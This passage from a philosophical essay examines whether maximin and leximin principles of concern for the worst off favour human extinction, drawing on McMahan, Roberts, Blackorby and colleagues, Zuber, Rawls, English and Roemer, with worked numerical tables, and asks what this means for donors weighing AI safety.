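2. If humanity goes extinct, those people will never exist, so fewer people will be near the bottom.
3. A principle that puts the worst off first cares about the bottom, and the good lives that extinction also prevents can't make up for it.
4. So the principle favours extinction.

The reader allows three exceptions. The argument fails if people can find another way to guarantee that no future life is worse than not existing. It also fails if the process of extinction makes somebody's life worse than any life that would otherwise follow. The third is that humanity's survival might prevent even worse lives among animals that outlive us, new forms of intelligent life or aliens.

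Nobody can guarantee what the first exception requires, since some people in every country already have lives with more suffering than good. An AI that tortured people might satisfy the second, but one that killed everybody quickly probably wouldn't. The third is too speculative to rely on, and people also make many animals' lives worse.

The post's author replied that the difference principle applies to laws and institutions, not to every action. The author argued that if it forbade any action that helped cause an unjust inequality, it would forbid having a child who turned out to be badly off, and almost every other action. The author jokingly called this a "Rawlsian Paralysis Argument".

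This is a good defence of Rawls, but it is less useful to a donor who already uses the principle to choose between charities. A donor who applies concern for the worst off to the whole future needs another reason to reject the argument.

### Five possible people

Suppose two people are alive, whose lives as a whole will be worth 20 and 10 whatever happens. If humanity survives, three more people will be born, with lives worth 40, 30 and 1. If it doesn't survive, that will be because nobody has children, so no one will die early. A life worth 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, so even the life worth 1 is worth living, though barely.

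| Person | Humanity survives | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, alive now | 20 | 20 |
| Ben, alive now | 10 | 10 |
| Cal, not yet born | 40 | – |
| Dee, not yet born | 30 | – |
| Eve, not yet born | 1 | – |

The result depends on what the donor puts in place of the dashes.

| Rule | Lowest level if humanity survives | Lowest level if extinct | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over everyone who ever lives | 1 | 10 | Extinction |
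| Maximin over present people | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Non-existence has no level | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Non-existence counts as 0 | 1 | 0 | Survival |

Maximin over everyone who ever lives ranks extinction above survival, even though survival has the higher total (101 compared with 30) and the higher average (20.2 compared with 15). This is because Eve would be the worst-off person, although her life is worth living. This result goes further than the reader's argument, which was about lives worse than not existing.

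The rule's implication is worse if AI causes the extinction by killing Ana and Ben, which lowers their levels to 5 and 2. The lowest level is then 2 with extinction and 1 without it, so the rule ranks AI killing two people above Eve being born. The two rules that produced a tie now favour survival, by 10 to 2.

Those two rules can still disagree. The third rule compares two outcomes by looking only at people who exist in both, so it ignores Eve if her existence depends on the choice but counts her if she will exist either way. Suppose humanity will survive anyway, and Ana can give up 1 to raise Eve from 1 to 15. Under maximin over present people, the sacrifice brings no benefit, because the lowest level is still Ben's 10. Under the third rule, the sacrifice is better, because it raises the lowest level from 1 to 10. The third rule is therefore the better one for anyone who thinks people should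 leave a decent world to their descendants.

The last rule favours survival, but only if every future life is worth living. If Eve's life were worth −5, we would be comparing −5 with 0, and the rule would favour extinction. This is close to the reader's original argument, which treats not existing as better than a bad life.

### Whether a person who never exists can be worse off

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks extinction would be the worst practically possible outcome, partly because of the people who would never live. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) replies that McMahan's explanation is incomplete.

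McMahan starts from Jonathan Glover's case in which everyone can take a pill that makes them better off but infertile. In Roberts's version, the value of existing people's lives rises from 8 to 10, and a great many future people who would have had lives worth 10 never exist. McMahan believes that taking the pill makes things worse. Since every existing person gains, he concludes that the reason must be what future people miss. In his view, they matter for their own sakes even though they never exist, and a good life would have benefited them.

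Roberts accepts all of this. She also accepts that existing can be better for a happy person than never existing, which McMahan denies. But she points out that a person can matter without every loss to that person mattering. On her view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. So a miserable child's suffering counts against having the child, but the happiness a child would have had doesn't count against having no child.

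This fits what many people think about having children. Broome describes a couple who could have a child with a good life and decide not to. Most people think the couple do nothing wrong, which suggests that adding a happy person is morally neutral. The same people would object to the couple having a child who was certain to have a short life full of suffering.

McMahan argues that if a child's future misery is a reason not to create the child, a child's future happiness should be a reason to create one, since just as much is at stake. Roberts answers that a miserable child who is created exists to suffer the loss, but if a happy child is never created, nobody exists to suffer one. She argues only that McMahan can't assume this difference is irrelevant, and doesn't claim to have proved that it matters.

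His second argument concerns a distant planet that people could settle. Many settlers would have good lives, and a much smaller number would certainly have bad ones. If the good lives don't count in favour of settling the planet, the bad ones seem to make settling it wrong. That conclusion is hard to believe, and the same reasoning would make it wrong for humanity to continue.

Roberts agrees that settling the planet is permissible, but her reason is that, before anyone knows who will have a bad life, each possible settler has a much better chance of a good one. She compares this with a parent whose child will have a life worth 0 unless the parent takes a gamble that will probably make it much better but might make it terrible. Taking the gamble can be permissible, even if it turns out badly.

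A donor can apply the same idea to the small example. If Cal, Dee and Eve are each equally likely to get any of the three future lives, each can expect 23.7, which is more than Ben's 10. Ex ante maximin over all five people then scores survival and extinction equally, and it favours survival if extinction would also cut Ben's life short. But Roberts still ranks the settled planet, with its miserable minority, below the empty one, so her answer helps donors who judge by people's prospects much more than those who judge by results.

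Roberts also asks whether bringing twenty happy children into existence could make up for letting a two-year-old's well-being fall from 10 to 0. She thinks not, and most people would agree. This is a strong objection to neglecting an existing child for the sake of future births, but it doesn't show that future happiness counts for nothing. Future happiness might count for much less than an existing child's well-being. Roberts complains that people who hold this intermediate view rarely say how much less, but most views that weigh one thing against another have the same difficulty.

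McMahan admits that his position leads to a dilemma. If the reason to create happy people is weak, so is the reason to prevent extinction, as far as that reason depends on future people's happiness. If the reason to create happy people is strong, people have a duty to have children much more often than most of us would accept.

A maximin donor who sides with McMahan has a further problem. The small example had only three possible future people, but in reality there are always more people who could have been born and weren't. If they all count as being at 0, the lowest level is never above 0, and no donation can raise it. So even if never existing is a real loss, a donor who treats the people who never exist as the worst off has no way to help the worst off.

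### Leximin for populations of different sizes

Leximin compares the worst-off person in each of two outcomes, then the second worst off if those tie, and so on, so it needs populations of the same size. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Leximin population ethics*, extend it to populations of different sizes. One of their rules uses a fixed critical level, the level of wellbeing at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. We add imaginary people at this level to the smaller population until the sizes match, then apply ordinary leximin.

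For the five people above, the survival list is always 1, 10, 20, 30, 40. The extinction list needs three additions.

| Critical level | Extinction list | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 | Survival |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 10, 20 | Survival, at the second place |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5, 10, 20 | Extinction |

Ana and Ben have the same levels in both lists, so they make no difference. If extinction leaves existing lives as they are, the rule ranks survival higher when the worst future life is above the critical level, and extinction higher when it is below, however many excellent future lives there would be.

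People who are already dead drop out of the comparison in the same way. One of the main assumptions Blackorby and colleagues use to derive the rule is that the well-being of the dead should make no difference. This matters for the argument that the difference principle favours extinction. Strict maximin over everybody in history might rank extinction and survival equally, because somebody in the past has probably already had as bad a life as anyone ever will. Under leximin, that person's life cancels out, and the ranking depends on the first difference between the outcomes, which is likely to be a bad life that extinction would prevent.

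If the critical level is 0 or higher, billions of future births will almost certainly include somebody whose life falls below it. This kind of leximin would therefore favour survival only if an AI catastrophe made somebody's life worse than the worst future life. Lowering the critical level far enough would avoid this result, but creating miserable people would then count as an improvement.

Another odd result, which Zuber (2018) points out in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, is that the rule can rank a population with excellent lives below one that has a single extra person and much worse lives. With a critical level of 5, for example, two people at 100 are worse than three people at 6, because the first list becomes 5, 100, 100, and its lowest level is below 6. Comparing only the lowest levels, as Walter Bossert proposed in 1990, has the opposite fault. One person at 11 is better than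 ten billion people if a single one of them is at 10.

Zuber's alternative multiplies the lowest level by a weight that can grow with the size of the population. If the weight is the number of people, survival scores 5 (5 × 1) and extinction scores 20 (2 × 10). But survival would score higher if it meant that more than 20 people would ever live, all at a level of at least 1. A weight that grows without limit leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a big enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. The weight has to level off to avoid this conclusion.

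Zuber doesn't adjust levels below zero. If Eve's life were worth −1, survival would score −1 no matter how many happy people also existed, and extinction would still score 20. So making the rule more favorable to large populations doesn't answer the argument for extinction, which is about lives that are bad for the people who live them.

### What Rawls thought generations owe each other

Mogensen notes in *The good news about just saving* that Rawls mainly asked how much each generation should save for later ones. Rawls called his answer the just savings principle. Savings include the knowledge and working institutions that people pass on, as well as money and machines.

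The original position makes this question difficult because parties who all belong to the same generation and care only about themselves will agree to use everything up. In 1971 Rawls dealt with this by assuming they were heads of households who care about their children.

Jane English, a philosopher who had studied with Rawls, criticised this solution in 1977. *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* gives three of her objections. First, Rawls had wanted to assume as little as possible about what the parties feel, and parental love is a large assumption. Second, he didn't say how much the parents care, so they might be willing to starve to send their children to college, or only to buy a cheaper car. Third, some people have no children and some children have no family, so love within households can't explain why people in general should save for future people in general.

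English proposed that the parties come from different generations. Any of them might live after others have used everything up, so they would all want a rule that requires saving. Such a rule could require poor people early in history to make sacrifices for richer descendants, which the difference principle would forbid. English therefore asked only the best-off members of each generation to save for the worst-off members of later ones, after doing all they can for the worst off of their own time.

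Savings would grow slowly under her rule, but she thought small sacrifices could do a lot, because maintaining machines and writing down knowledge costs much less than starting again. The rule also lets a government borrow to help poor people today and leave richer future generations to repay the debt. Donors who accept this order of priorities therefore have a reason to help the present poor before investing in a richer future.

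Rawls later stopped treating the parties as heads of households. They are still contemporaries, but they have to choose a savings rule that they would want earlier generations to have followed. This gives them a reason to save even without the assumption that they love their children.

Neither Rawls's version nor English's requires a generation to have successors. English's parties live at different times but, like Rawls's, they all exist. Both versions are about what to leave for people who will come, so if a generation has no children, it leaves no one too little. English doubted that justice would require a very poor society to begin building centuries of progress and culture, though people might want to do so for other reasons.

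The post suggests adding possible people to the original position and assuming that they would prefer a good life to none. They would then want as many future people as the difference principle allows. This lets the theory account for extinction, but it also brings back the earlier difficulties. Possible people who would have miserable lives would prefer not to exist, and if the parties followed maximin, they might care more about avoiding misery than about being born.

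Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on what anyone owes to future people. As Fanciullo explains, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that we have reasons to keep the chain of generations going because humanity itself is valuable, not only because future lives would be good. A donor who wants to help the worst off can accept this, but it is a separate reason to give to AI safety. The people killed in an AI catastrophe would also be wronged, and Porter and Gibbons's better argument relies on that harm.

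### When any generation might be the last

Rawls didn't apply maximin to generations, but economists have. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre (2009), in *Intergenerational Justice when Future Worlds Are Uncertain*, ask how an impartial planner should share resources over time if humanity might die out. Roemer (2009) describes the model in *The ethics of distribution in a warming planet*. One average person represents each generation, and each generation has the same chance p of being the last. The chance that humanity lasts exactly T generations is then p × (1 − p)^(T − 1). If u₁ is the first generation's level of well-being, u₂ the second's and so on, a maximin planner chooses the path with the highest value of

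sum over T of p × (1 − p)^(T − 1) × min(u₁, …, u_T)

This is ex post maximin with generations in place of individuals.

In the paper's model of an economy that can save and educate its children, the planner doesn't always give less to distant generations, even though they may never exist. Let k be the amount of skill the next generation gains from each unit of teaching. If (1 − p) × k is greater than 1, the best path is the same one the planner would choose if humanity were certain to last forever.

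Roemer takes the chance of extinction to be 0.1% a year, or about 2.5% per 25-year generation, and k to be about 20. That gives 19.5, far above 1. Education is so productive in the model that earlier generations give up little to provide for later ones, so there is no need to provide less for people who might not exist. Roemer (2011), in *Intergenerational and international equity in a warming planet*, reports that the result also holds in a more detailed climate model if the chance of extinction is below 0.24% a year. A 10% chance by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would be about 0.14% a year, which is below that limit.

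Maximin across generations can rule out a small sacrifice by one generation even when later ones would gain a lot. In one of the climate scenarios, the best maximin path makes every generation about 31% better off than people were in 2000. If the first generation accepted being less than 1% worse off than that, each later generation could be 28% better off than the one before, and the fourth would have 2.7 times the level of 2000. Roemer thinks this sacrifice might well be appealing. He also says that a model with only one person in each generation leaves out a strong argument for growth, that it usually helps the very poor.

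This doesn't mean that a maximin planner can ignore ways of preventing extinction. The model assumes that nothing people do affects the chance of extinction, an assumption Roemer calls "highly unreasonable but simplifying". AI safety research is an attempt to lower that chance.

If the planner can change the chance of extinction, plain maximin gives no reason to reduce it. Suppose every generation has a level of 100. The lowest level is then 100 whether humanity lasts for one generation or a thousand. A programme that removed all risk of extinction but lowered the present generation's level by 1 would reduce the lowest level to 99. The model also assumes that extinction comes between generations, so it leaves out the early deaths that gave maximin donors a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe.

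Llavador and his co-authors also consider an extended maximin rule, which multiplies the lowest level in a history of T generations by

1 + (T − 1) × θ

where θ is a number from 0 to 1. Roemer points out that this rule values the length of human existence, while the ordinary one doesn't. The planner can still ignore the chance of extinction under the extended rule if it is fixed and education is productive enough. But if the planner can lower it, θ becomes very important.

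Suppose a programme permanently cuts the chance of extinction from 2.5% to 1.25% per generation. Humanity would then last 80 generations on average instead of 40. The table shows the largest share of its well-being that the present generation could give up with the programme still being worthwhile, assuming all generations would otherwise be equally well off.

| θ | Largest share worth giving up |
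|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary maximin) | 0% |
| 0.001 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 1 | 50% |

Even a tiny θ can justify a large sacrifice to prevent extinction. But the planner can't derive θ from concern for the worst off, because a longer future doesn't make anybody better off. A donor who chooses a positive θ also holds a separate belief that it is good for humanity to last.

Research on climate policies that can change the risk of extinction supports the same conclusion. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean et al.) compares policies using utilitarian rules with different degrees of concern about inequality. It finds that the risk of extinction affects the choice of policy more than other climate damage does. The most ambitious policy usually does best under rules that favour large populations and give little weight to inequality, although in some cases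 giving more weight to inequality favours it instead.
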